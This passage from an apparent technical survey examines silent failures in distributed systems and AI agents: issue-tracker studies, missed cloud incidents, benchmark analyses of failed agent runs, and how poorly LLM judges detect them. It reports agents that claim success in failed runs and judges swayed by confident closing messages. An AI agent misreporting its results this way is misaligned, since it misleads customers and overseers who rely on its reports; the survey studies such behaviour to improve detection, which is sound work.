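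However, repeat contact is a noisy measure, because 43 percent of all chats in the trial led to another contact. At that rate, a comparison of 3,874 pairs can reliably detect only a rise of about three percentage points or more. The agent could have left about 100 more customers with an unsolved problem, in chats that raised no alarm, without producing a statistically significant difference.

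## How often ordinary software fails without an error

Few companies have published outcome data on agents, but software developers have recorded failures for much longer. Many projects have an *issue tracker*, a database where users and developers open a ticket for each bug. These tickets give a rough idea of how often a program doesn't work as intended but neither crashes nor returns an error.

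In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) read tickets from nine distributed systems. They looked for *silent semantic violations*, failures in which a system breaks one of its guarantees but keeps running and gives no explicit error signal. These failures are "clean" in the first sense, error-free, but their shape may still be abnormal.

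### An entry that should have disappeared

One of the nine systems, ZooKeeper, helps other programs coordinate, for instance by keeping a list of which ones are running. A program can create a temporary entry in ZooKeeper, which is supposed to delete the entry when the program's session ends. Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, used these entries to list its consumers, the programs that read the messages. In one production failure, a consumer crashed but its entry remained. ZooKeeper gave no sign of a fault, and other programs kept looking up the entry and trying to connect to the crashed consumer.

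The failure occurred because ZooKeeper closed a session in two steps, first deleting the session's entries and then removing the session. If a request to create an entry arrived between these steps, it succeeded, and nothing deleted the new entry. ZooKeeper later failed to delete closed sessions' entries for three other reasons: updates in the wrong order, a faulty error handler and an unexpected change to a server's clock.

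Kafka had a silent failure that closely resembles an agent's false success. It is supposed to confirm a message only after a minimum number of machines have stored it. In one case, a machine switched from leader to follower and back, and some messages disappeared. Their senders had received a response with no error, so nothing prompted them to send the messages again.

### Nine systems and 747 tickets

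Lou and colleagues started with 38,786 tickets for resolved bugs in server code, leaving out those with minor priority. They randomly sampled 1,922, of which 747 described potential production failures. After they removed crashes, aborts, memory exhaustion and anything else with a clear error signal, 268 silent failures remained.

| System | Purpose | Production failures sampled | Silent | Share |
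|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Search | 46 | 26 | 57% |
| Cassandra | Database | 54 | 25 | 46% |
| Mesos | Cluster management | 47 | 21 | 45% |
| Kafka | Messaging | 92 | 39 | 42% |
| HDFS | File storage | 52 | 22 | 42% |
| HBase | Database | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| ZooKeeper | Coordination | 102 | 36 | 35% |
| CephFS | File storage | 123 | 37 | 30% |
| MongoDB | Database | 151 | 30 | 20% |

Lou and colleagues report an average silent failure rate of 39 percent, which weights the nine systems equally. Pooling all the tickets gives a lower rate, 36 percent, because CephFS and MongoDB have low rates but supplied more than a third of the tickets. They supplied so many because the researchers kept sampling any system whose first draw contained too few silent failures.

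MongoDB's share may be low because its developers leave many internal checks on in production, so a broken guarantee is more likely to cause a crash than to pass unnoticed. Developers usually turn such checks off in released software because they make it slower and less stable, and some MongoDB users did get crashes after upgrading. Only one system uses this approach, so other differences could also explain the result.

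Lou and colleagues then studied 109 of the silent failures closely. Developers had rated 45 percent of them "blocker" (serious enough to hold up a release) or "critical" (with severe consequences such as data loss), compared with 23 percent of all production failures sampled. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers preferred tickets with plenty of discussion, which serious bugs probably attract.

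In 87 percent of these failures, the system broke a guarantee that its developers had stated in the documentation, a command description or a configuration setting, so unclear requirements explain few of them. At least one existing test covered the broken guarantee in 73 percent of the failures, but the tests usually tried only one timing, one configuration or normal conditions. For example, HDFS sometimes reported the wrong length for a file in a snapshot, a saved copy of the file system. An existing test checked this length, and it would have exposed the bug if it had included one line from another test that creates an encrypted folder.

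In 40 percent of the cases, the system worked correctly at first and failed later. HDFS, for example, is supposed to spread copies of each block of data over several racks of machines, so that losing one rack does not destroy them all. In one case it placed a block's copies correctly, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack. A check right after the file was saved would have passed. Similarly, checking an agent's output at the end of its run cannot catch a failure that happens afterward.

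In 34 tickets, users explained how they noticed the problem. About a third had seen an error in another request, and the rest had seen something odd in logs, files or the performance of other tasks. One group of Cassandra users found deletion markers in data they had never deleted anything from. They stopped a migration in time and said they "were quite lucky". Many of these failures therefore raised no error but were visible to someone who looked in the right place.

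### Failures that users see before monitors do

A monitor can also miss a failure because it measures the wrong thing. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues describe faults in cloud systems that damage a component without stopping it. They call the key feature of these faults *differential observability*, meaning that the system's failure detectors may detect no fault while the applications that depend on the system malfunction. For example, a server might answer a monitor's short test message at once but drop customers' large requests.

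Gray failures are easier to catch than the stale ZooKeeper entry because measurements from the customer's side show general signs of them, such as timeouts. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) presents a tool that writes monitors for a program's own operations. The monitors caught 20 of 22 real partial failures, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds. A silent violation is harder to catch because the monitor has to check for the specific behavior the system guarantees.

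Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023) found in *Detection Is Better Than Cure* that monitors detected 96.7 percent of the incidents in 306 Microsoft cloud services in 2022. That share probably overstates how well monitors catch failures, because they open tickets themselves, including many that no engineer ever investigates.

Ganatra and colleagues examined 579 repairs that engineers made after monitors missed incidents or caught them late. In 40 percent of cases, the necessary data existed but no monitor checked for the problem. In 18 percent, the service did not record the necessary data, and in 13 percent, a monitor existed but used the wrong logic, such as too high a threshold. The monitors that engineers added most often checked behaviour specific to the service rather than its general health.

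About 27 percent of the incidents in this group led to outages. That rate doesn't apply to all missed incidents, because the researchers only included those with a written review, which Microsoft mostly reserves for serious cases. On average, incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported, and 3.75 times as long to bring under control.

Monitors do worse on generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's AI services, such as the one that hosts OpenAI's models, with an equal number from its other services. The incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024.

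| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control (Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The 13.7 percent for other services is about four times what Ganatra and colleagues' figures imply, although both studies used Microsoft's records. The share that people report evidently depends heavily on which tickets researchers include, so the gap between AI and other services in Chen and colleagues' table is more informative than either percentage alone. Part of that gap arises because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

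Chen and colleagues also classified the symptoms of severe AI incidents. In 14.5 percent, the service returned a bad result without an error, a symptom they call *invalid inference*. Most of these cases involved low-quality answers, and the rest faulty content filters. Slow or unavailable services and failed deployments made up the other 85.5 percent of incidents. Invalid inference can start in the hardware or software that runs the model. A faulty graphics chip can turn answers into gibberish, and code that ignores an error during deployment can leave a broken model answering requests.

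The 14.5 percent is well below the 39 percent for distributed systems, but the two numbers are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues counted only severe incidents, and a service that stops responding usually affects many customers at once.

### AI models that got worse without an error

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models:

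- From 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests there, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally gave high probability to words that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.
- In late August, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

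Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users did not catch the faults. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The complaints were also inconsistent, because each fault had different symptoms and affected different users. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared.

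Users were again the first to notice a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes. First, Anthropic deliberately reduced how long the agent thought by default, which it reversed after complaints. Second, an update was meant to delete the agent's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well. The agent kept calling tools without a record of why it had chosen them, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Third, a new instruction told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of tests had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop.

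The reasoning bug had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Its one measurable sign was that each affected request failed to reuse stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits early. A monitor on cost per session might therefore have raised an alarm, but it would not have shown that the agent's code had become worse.

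Some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by the time Anthropic explained the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had already called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Some of these problems would be easy to check for automatically. In August 2026, a customer posted *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* on OpenAI's forum, reporting that they had selected GPT-5.6 but the data attached to the response listed GPT-5.5-mini. No message had announced a switch. A program could compare the requested and listed models on every call with very little computation, though the check would work only if the service reports the model correctly.

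After users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had become worse, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team blamed a mixture of smaller bugs and gradual changes in behaviour. The team had found no single large problem behind a consistent decline.

### Making checks from old failures

When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test for it, but the guarantee the bug broke can fail again for a different reason, as happened in ZooKeeper. Lou and colleagues built Oathkeeper, a tool that turns such tests into rules for the running system.

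1. Oathkeeper runs the test on the repaired version of the program and on the faulty one, and records the operations and changes of state in each.
2. It looks for patterns in the record of the repaired version, using 18 templates. One template, $p \Rightarrow q$, means that operation $q$ follows every occurrence of operation $p$.
3. It keeps only the rules that the faulty version breaks.
4. It runs the system's other tests on the repaired version and discards any rule that fails there.
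5. It checks the remaining rules continually while the system is in use.

Suppose the repaired version performs the operations $a, b, c, a, b$ and the faulty version performs $a, b, c, a$. The first sequence supports three rules: $a \Rightarrow b$, $c \Rightarrow a$ and $c \Rightarrow b$. In the faulty sequence, no $b$ follows the last $a$ or the $c$, so $a \Rightarrow b$ and $c \Rightarrow b$ fail. Oathkeeper keeps these two and drops $c \Rightarrow a$, which can't help detect the bug because it holds in both versions.

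Oathkeeper produced 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka. Lou and colleagues then tested the rules on seven reproduced failures that had first appeared 9 to 34 months later and had different causes. The rules caught six of them, on average less than a second after the violation, and checking them reduced the systems' throughput by 1.27 percent.

The researchers chose newer failures that broke guarantees related to the old ones, so six out of seven is not the rate to expect for all silent failures. In a trial on working systems, between 4 and 12 percent of the activated rules raised false alarms, depending on the system. For HDFS, that amounts to about 70 faulty rules, which engineers would have to find and remove.

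Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) present a later tool, T2C, in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*. T2C turns ordinary test code into checks that run in production, so it does not need a past failure for each rule. A test normally covers one prepared example, so T2C analyses the code to work out a more general condition. It produced tens to hundreds of checks for four large systems, and these caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced.

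### From tickets to agent runs

The 39 percent figure for silent failures is a share of tickets, not of failed operations. A ticket describes a bug, which may have affected one request or millions. Anthropic's routing fault would be a single ticket, although at its peak it affected almost one in six requests to Sonnet 4. Studies of agents usually count failed runs, so their percentages measure something different.

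Issue trackers also omit failures that nobody noticed, and silent failures are the easiest to overlook. Let $o$ be the silent share among tickets, and suppose that people report a silent failure $r$ times as often as one with an error. The true silent share is then

$$s = \frac{o}{o + r(1-o)}$$

If people report silent failures half as often as other failures, 39 percent of tickets corresponds to 56 percent of actual failures. If they report them a quarter as often, it corresponds to 72 percent. Nobody has measured this ratio, $r$, for these systems. It could be above 1 if systems recover from many crashes by restarting and nobody opens a ticket, in which case 39 percent would be too high.

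The evidence on documentation and testing applies to agents more directly. These systems had written guarantees and a median of 1,309 test files each, but they still broke guarantees without an error. Less of an agent's task is usually written down in advance, because part of it appears only in the customer's message.

This also limits how well a tool like Oathkeeper would work for agents. Its templates mostly describe which operations and state changes should occur, and in what order. Such rules would miss the keyboard refund, because catching it requires comparing the refund with the complaint, which differs for every customer.

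Old failures are more useful when an agent breaks a standing rule. After the insurance agent granted a third payment arrangement to a customer who was allowed two, an engineer could write a check that counts a customer's arrangements before approving another. That check would catch later breaches of the limit whether the agent misread the policy, miscounted the earlier arrangements or never looked them up.

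## What share of agent failures leave a clean trace

On agent benchmarks, about a fifth to two thirds of failed runs contain no tool error. Only one benchmark provides usable data on the shape of failed runs, and roughly half to three quarters of its failed runs looked normal in shape. Estimates of how many failures would look plausible to someone reading the whole trace range from almost none to 43 percent.

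In the two most striking results in this literature, the agent recorded a success in 76 percent of failed runs, and the last step looked correct in 84 percent of failed runs. Neither figure is the share of failures that leave a clean trace. No study has measured any of these shares among consequential failures in live use.

### Failed runs without a tool error

The largest breakdown comes from Li and colleagues, who sorted the failed runs on their simulated business tasks into four groups. A program reads each trace and assigns the first label in the table that fits. The shares are averages over 14 models.

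| Label | When a run gets it | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | A tool returned an error, a precondition failed or a lookup found nothing, and the agent did not recover | 79.9% |
| No state-changing action | The agent never made a change that the task required | 2.9% |
| Incomplete user resolution | The agent's closing reply was incomplete, contradictory or premature | 7.0% |
| Wrong state update | The agent changed a record, but the result was wrong | 10.3% |

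The main label for about 20 percent of the failures is therefore something other than a tool problem. This average weights every model equally, although the weak models fail far more often than the strong ones. Weighting each model by its number of failures raises the share to about 24 percent.

Each run gets only one label, so the last row greatly understates how many runs left a wrong record. In a related analysis of 12 models, the final database differed from the correct one in 98.95 percent of failures.

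One run labelled "incomplete user resolution" shows how the labels overlap. A customer's $745 stand mixer had been stuck at a carrier's depot for 15 days past its delivery date. The agent looked up the order and the policy, correctly told her that she was not due any compensation, and opened a support ticket. It then marked the ticket as solved, when it should have left it on hold until the carrier sorted out the delivery, and ended with the fragment "In the meantime?" No tool returned an error during the run. The label reflects the odd ending but not the wrong ticket status.

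The true share of error-free failures could be higher or lower than 20 percent. It may be higher because the tool usage group includes lookups that found nothing, and a monitor that counts errors would not flag a search that worked properly but returned an empty list. It may be lower because the other three groups can include runs in which a tool returned an error and the agent recovered.

A tool error also seems to be weak evidence that a run failed. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 percent of its runs and averaged 1.68 tool errors per run. If all those errors had occurred in failed runs, each failed run would have averaged five errors in about ten tool calls. More likely, many successful runs also contained an error or two. If so, an operator who raised an alarm at every tool error would have to review many sound runs.

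Li and colleagues also counted how many failures would pass three simple tests, each stricter than the last. They used 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed.

- In 84.9 percent of the failed runs, the agent ended the conversation properly, with a final message that declared the task finished and asked no question.
- In 80.9 percent, it also made at least one tool call that changes records.
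- In 67.2 percent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

The last figure is compatible with the finding that 80 percent of failures involve a tool problem, because the third test covers only the final tool response. An agent might fail to update a booking, carry on as if it had succeeded, and then close the support ticket without trouble. Together, the figures suggest that at least four in ten failures have an unresolved tool problem somewhere in the trace but end normally. This estimate is approximate because the two analyses cover different sets of models. A monitor could detect these problems if it checked every tool response rather than only the last.

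*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives a more direct count. Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. For one test, they pooled runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and dropped every failure in which a tool had returned an error, which left 73 failures. The run counts in their appendix imply that the pool contained 315 runs and 253 failures, so in about 29 percent of the failures no tool had returned an error.

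The test for errors was broad. A program looked for words such as "error", "not found", "invalid" and "denied" in the tools' responses, so an ordinary search that found no match could count as an error. The small model also made many crude mistakes. In one retail run, it tried to exchange items on order #W0000000, a number it had made up, and the tool returned an error because the order did not exist. A stronger model would probably make fewer calls like this, so a larger share of its failures would contain no errors.

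The traces that Barke and colleagues annotated support this. They ran GPT-4o once on each of 115 τ-bench retail tasks and studied all 39 failed runs. Annotators first marked every point where the agent made no progress towards a correct outcome, including invalid tool calls. They then chose the critical failure, the first one from which the agent did not recover.

The 39 runs contained 52 marked failures: one critical failure in each run and 13 others. At most 13 runs therefore had a second marked failure. Only one critical failure was a system failure, and none was an invalid call or a block by a safety guardrail. So at least 25 of the 39 runs, or 64 percent, showed no sign of a tool error, provided the annotators marked every rejected call.

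The share is even higher for critical failures across all 170 runs in the AgentRx benchmark. The paper's percentages imply that only 19 of these failures, or 11 percent, had a cause that normally produces an explicit sign.

| Source of the runs | Failed runs | Critical failure with an explicit sign |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail tasks | 39 | 1 (3%) |
| Incident reports from a cloud service | 42 | 6 (14%) |
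| Web and file tasks | 44 | 10 (23%) |
| Two earlier collections of agent failures | 45 | 2 (4%) |

The most common causes in the other 89 percent were misreading a tool's output (52 runs) and departing from the instructions or plan (41 runs). Both can happen even when the tools work correctly.

The 89 percent figure covers only the decisive mistake, and the rest of the trace can contain other errors. On the web and file tasks, annotators marked 295 failures in 44 runs, and 68 percent of these runs had at least two. TRAIL is a collection of 143 agent traces in which people marked errors by hand. According to Naagarajan and Streif, 81 percent of its traces contain more than one error, and the average is about four per trace. A monitor could therefore flag many of these runs for an error that had little to do with their failure.

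The last row of the table includes 35 runs from MAST, an earlier study of systems in which several agents work together. MAST sorts failures by whether they arose in the system's design, coordination or verification. These categories don't separate runs with tool errors from runs without them, since a coordination failure can occur either way. Barke and colleagues' new labels make the runs usable here, but five runs from each of seven kinds of task are too few for a precise share.

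The range of a fifth to two thirds comes from the 20 to 24 percent in Li and colleagues, the 29 percent in SILENT-Bench and the 64 percent or more of GPT-4o's retail failures. The last two figures come from the same benchmark, so at least part of the spread is due to differences in the agents and in what counts as an error. The 89 percent figure is too high as an estimate for whole traces.

### Failed runs with a normal shape

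A failed run can repeat a call or take an unusual path without any tool error. Naagarajan and Streif checked for repetition in a larger set of 660 SILENT-Bench runs, 596 of which had failed. They counted how often the agent repeated an identical tool call and how often it repeated the same move from one tool to another.

The study found some repetition in 27.2 percent of the failed runs and 14.1 percent of the successful ones. A loop detector would have had nothing to detect in the other 73 percent of failures.

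Most of these agents failed by stopping too early. In one airline run, a larger model from the same family looked up the customer's details and then transferred the conversation to a human without changing the reservation. The trace is short, contains no error and ends with a polite message.

The 73 percent figure probably overstates the share of failures that look fully normal, because a very short run can itself be suspicious. In a smaller set from the same benchmark, 27 of 144 failures (19 percent) consisted of a single action, and such runs always pass the repetition test because they have nothing to repeat. If the same proportion held in the larger set, about 54 percent of failures would contain more than one action and no repetition. Some of the short runs may still look normal, because a few τ-bench tasks require no change to the records and a quick transfer can be the right response.

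Normal run length also depends on the task. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. A single length limit for both would flag the wrong runs in at least one of them.

This evidence covers a narrow kind of failure. The agent in the larger set succeeded in only 64 of its 660 runs, and it typically failed by giving up. Agents that work in a Linux terminal seem to fail more visibly. Rahman and colleagues found that faulty actions made up 45 percent of mistakes in their terminal and software runs, with rejected commands and repeated actions among the most common. Fewer of those failures probably leave a normal-looking trace, but they don't report the share.

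### Failed runs in which readers found no mistake

Rahman and colleagues also provide the closest measurement of the third sense of clean, plausible in content. Annotators could not identify a first mistake in 588 failed runs, about 43 percent of the failures in the collection. Rahman and colleagues call these failures diffuse because the run goes wrong gradually.

Many of these runs would probably not seem plausible to an ordinary reader. The annotators counted a decision as a mistake only if it changed something. An agent that spent all its allotted steps reading irrelevant files might never make a mistake by this definition, but a reader would easily see that it had not done the job.

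A benchmark fault can also make a run count as failed when the agent made no mistake at any step, for example if a test wrongly rejects a correct patch. The software runs in this collection come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two related benchmarks, and OpenAI's audits found broken tests in the first two.

An agent can also fail a task without doing anything that looks wrong if it relies on an unsupported statement from a simulated customer. Li and colleagues had two LLM judges check whether the customers in their benchmark stuck to the facts they had been given. The judges found at least one unsupported statement in 895 of 9,157 conversations, or 9.8 percent. Human reviewers agreed with the judges much less often on a sample of flagged statements than on accepted ones, so the true rate is probably lower.

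Barke and colleagues got a very different result. Their annotators identified a critical failure in all 170 runs, which would mean that none was plausible in content. For the cloud-service runs, this follows from the researchers' choice to include only runs with at least one agent failure. For τ-bench, however, they read every failed run and found a critical failure in each.

The definition explains part of the difference. Barke and colleagues counted any point at which the agent failed to make progress, whatever the reason. In 21 of the 170 runs, the agent failed because the user had not supplied information it needed, which is not always the agent's mistake. Rahman and colleagues might have recorded no first mistake in some of those runs.

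Failures are also easier to find in hindsight. A reader who knows that a run failed keeps looking until something explains the failure, but a reviewer at a company usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong. A reader who knows that the insurance agent's run failed will probably look up the limit on payment arrangements and find the breach, while a reviewer working through a hundred mostly correct runs may miss it.

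The share of failures whose content looks plausible therefore depends on what the reader knows. The 43 percent figure is a reasonable upper estimate for benchmark failures, but the evidence does not support a lower limit much above zero.

The 84 percent figure comes from the same annotations by Rahman and colleagues. They call a failure silent if the run did not solve the task but the annotators had labelled its last step correct. In software and terminal work, 84.1 percent of failed runs were silent. In a chart in the same paper, the overall share is 83.5 percent, with 70.7 percent for software and 87.6 percent for terminal tasks.

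We can infer little from this share about the rest of the trace. If an agent misconfigures a server in step 7 and displays the configuration file in step 24, its last step, that last step counts as correct because just reading something is never an error under the labelling rules. The labels also cover only the agent's reasoning and action, so an error message might follow even a "correct" last step.

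About half of the 84 percent are diffuse failures, which have no wrong steps and so end on a correct one. In most of the rest, someone who read the earlier steps could find a mistake. The figure is a good reason not to judge a run by its ending, but it does not mean that five out of six failures leave a clean trace.

### Failed runs in which the agent claims success

False success is easier to count than a clean trace because researchers only need to compare the agent's claim with the result. Advani made this comparison for 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Eight models served simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, and the benchmark scored 1,730 of the runs as failed.

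A program sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set has phrases for claiming completion, such as "successfully", "has been cancelled" or "all set". The second has phrases for admitting failure, handing the customer over or asking a further question, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A message with phrases from only the first set counts as a false success, and one with phrases from only the second counts as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither count as ambiguous.

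| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

In total, 616 failures were false successes. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand, half false successes and half honest failures, and agreed with 91.5 percent of them. The labeling errors went in both directions at similar rates, so correcting them would barely change the total. The 361 ambiguous messages matter more, because if all of them were false successes, the share would rise from 36 to 56 percent.

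The telecom figure may be so low because the simulated customer there can check the result independently. It also lowers the total, so the 45 to 47 percent for airline and retail is a better guide to work in which the customer cannot check the result.

Advani found a higher share in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping. When an AppWorld agent finishes, it can record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the researcher does not have to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent.

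This share depends heavily on which runs the analysis includes. Advani left out two agent designs that always record a success when they finish, because their records carry no information. The analysis also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. If just 1,000 of those were failures by the included designs, counting them would bring the share below 50 percent. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also several generations old. The 75.8 percent is best read as how often these older agents claimed success when they failed and recorded a claim.

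Neither figure measures the share of failures that leave a clean trace, because a false success can have an obvious error in its trace and an honest failure can have none. The false success rate measures how often an agent's report would mislead a customer or employee who relied on it, so it is more relevant to harm than to whether a monitor would notice the failure.

### Consequential failures in live use

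Benchmark researchers usually give every failed run equal weight, whether the agent gave up or paid the wrong customer. The share of clean traces could be very different among failures that do damage.

Naagarajan and Streif tested how often the agent made its task impossible to complete. They restored the database to its state after each step of a failed run, applied the correct actions and checked whether they could still reach the required end state. In 66 of the 596 failures (11 percent), the agent took a step that made this impossible. In the others, a person could still have completed the task. In a similar test of GPT-4.1's failures on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the share was 87 percent. A company can therefore learn little about harmful failures from an average over all failures unless it knows how often its own agent fails in each way.

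The figures from Li and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often failures that change something leave a clean trace. In 64,586 failed runs, the agent ended the conversation properly and made at least one call of a kind that changes records. In 53,697 of these runs, or 83 percent, the last tool response contained no error. But this estimate covers only the last response, and it counts a duplicate support ticket the same as a wrong refund. The tasks are also synthetic, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the tasks represent business work in general.

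The share could be higher or lower in live use than in a benchmark. Companies tend to give agents work they mostly do well, while benchmark designers look for tasks that agents often fail. Real customers also misremember details and change their minds, unlike the cooperative customers in this benchmark. An agent that follows a customer's mistaken account would leave a more plausible trace than one that misreads a database.

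A company's list of known incidents would probably understate the share of failures that leave a clean trace, just as issue trackers may understate silent failures in ordinary software. An unbiased estimate requires a random sample of live runs and a reliable check of each result. The sample has to be large. Suppose 2 percent of runs fail and 30 percent of those failures are consequential. To estimate the clean share to within ten percentage points, a company would need about 96 consequential failures, and therefore about 16,000 runs. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take about 5,300 hours. An automatic check that caught every failure would reduce the reading to the 320 failed runs, or about 107 hours, but companies rarely have such a check for live work.

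The published figures therefore apply only to the failures that each study counted:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | Closest sense of "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Failed runs whose main label is not a tool problem, averaged over 14 models | 20% | Error-free, roughly |
| Li and colleagues | Failed runs that ended properly, included a record-changing call and had no error in the last tool response (53,697 of 79,853) | 67% | Error-free, last response only |
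| Naagarajan and Streif | Failed τ-bench runs by a small model with no tool error (73 of about 253) | 29% | Error-free |
| Barke and colleagues | Failed τ-bench retail runs by GPT-4o with no marked tool failure (at least 25 of 39) | 64% or more | Error-free |
| Barke and colleagues | Failed runs whose critical failure need not produce an error (about 151 of 170) | 89% | Error-free, decisive mistake only |
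| Naagarajan and Streif | Failed τ-bench runs with no repeated call or move between tools (out of 596) | 73% | Normal in shape, repetition only |
| Rahman and colleagues | Failed runs in which annotators found no first mistake (588 of about 1,370) | 43% | Plausible in content, upper estimate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Failed software and terminal runs that ended on a step labelled correct | 84% | None, because it covers only the last step |
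| Advani | Failed τ²-bench runs in which the agent claimed success (616 of 1,730) | 36% | None, because it measures false success |
| Advani | Failed AppWorld runs with a recorded status in which the agent recorded success (1,425 of 1,879) | 76% | None, because it measures false success |

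## Whether a reader of the trace can find the clean failures

A trace with no tool error and an ordinary shape can still contain a visible mistake, such as the wrong item number in the keyboard refund. People who favour watching the trace expect the problem to shrink as LLM judges get better at reading. Those who favour output verification reply that even a perfect reader can't find evidence that nobody recorded. Which side is right depends on how much the recorded data differ between failed and successful runs, and how much of that difference judges notice.

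### A limit on every detector

Suppose an engineer records features such as tool names, durations and step counts for many failed and successful runs. The *total variation distance* $d$ between the two groups is the largest difference in how often any pattern of features occurs in them. If 40 percent of failed runs and 30 percent of successful runs have more than ten steps, and no other pattern differs more, $d$ is 0.1. It is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both groups, and 1 if no failed run has the same features as a successful one.

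*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that no detector working from those features can exceed

$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

The paper is about telling AI text from human text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions. It follows from a simpler fact, stated in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026): the share of failures a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $d$. AUROC is the average share caught over all false-alarm rates $x$ from 0 to 1. That share is at most $x + d$ until it reaches 1, so the average is at most

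$$\int_0^{1-d}(x+d)\,dx + d = \frac{1-d^2}{2} + d$$

which is the same expression.

| Distance $d$ | Highest possible AUROC | Most failures caught if 10% of successful runs raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 60% |

Under default logging, the refund for the keyboard and the correct refund for the lamp leave the same four tool names and durations. For that pair $d$ is 0, so even a better model couldn't tell them apart. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes the same situation for judges that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The researchers inserted faults into correct runs and showed a judge both versions. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge read the same text twice and flagged both runs. An evaluation that counted only the flagged faulty runs would have credited the judge with catching the fault.

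The limit depends on what the engineer records. Adding the tool arguments or the final state of the database can't lower $d$ and will often raise it. Pooling runs can also help. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows with the number of independent samples from the same source, and that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/d^2$ samples, or about a hundred when $d$ is 0.1. A reader might therefore detect a fault shared by a hundred runs even if no single run looks suspicious.

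The formula also works in reverse, so if some detector reaches an AUROC of $A$, $d$ must be at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$. We can conclude much less about $d$ from a low AUROC, because a different detector might do better on the same data.

### Judges and simple classifiers

Advani tested whether LLM judges could tell false successes from true ones on τ²-bench. The test set had roughly 95 false successes and 105 true successes, plus some honest failures for a separate comparison. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judged the runs under five conditions: using the full run, the run without its closing message, only the customer's requests and the tool data, the full run with a checklist to work through, or the full run reviewed turn by turn.

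No combination reached an AUROC of 0.65. The best was 0.640, for Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, and GPT-4o never got above 0.545.

Three of the judges also tried the task with the benchmark's specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken. Sonnet scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.576 on the same full runs without it. Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it. That is slightly too harsh, because Sonnet did score higher with the specification. But a judge that can compare the expected actions with the actual ones should do far better than 0.632, so missing evidence is not the main explanation.

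The judges seem to have relied on how the agent ended the conversation, and false successes end with confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs whose endings admitted failure, regardless of the outcome.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in the closing message, using runs already labelled as false or true successes. On tasks absent from the training data, a classifier built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a linear model reached 0.85. If these scores are sound, $d$ is at least 0.42, so the text contained a good deal of information that the judges missed.

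On AppWorld, a classifier that read only the sequence of calls scored 0.95 at separating failed runs where the agent claimed success from failed runs where it admitted failure. It learned, for example, that agents often read data repeatedly and then declared success without changing anything. The test included no successful runs, so it does not show that the classifier can recognise a failed run among successful ones.

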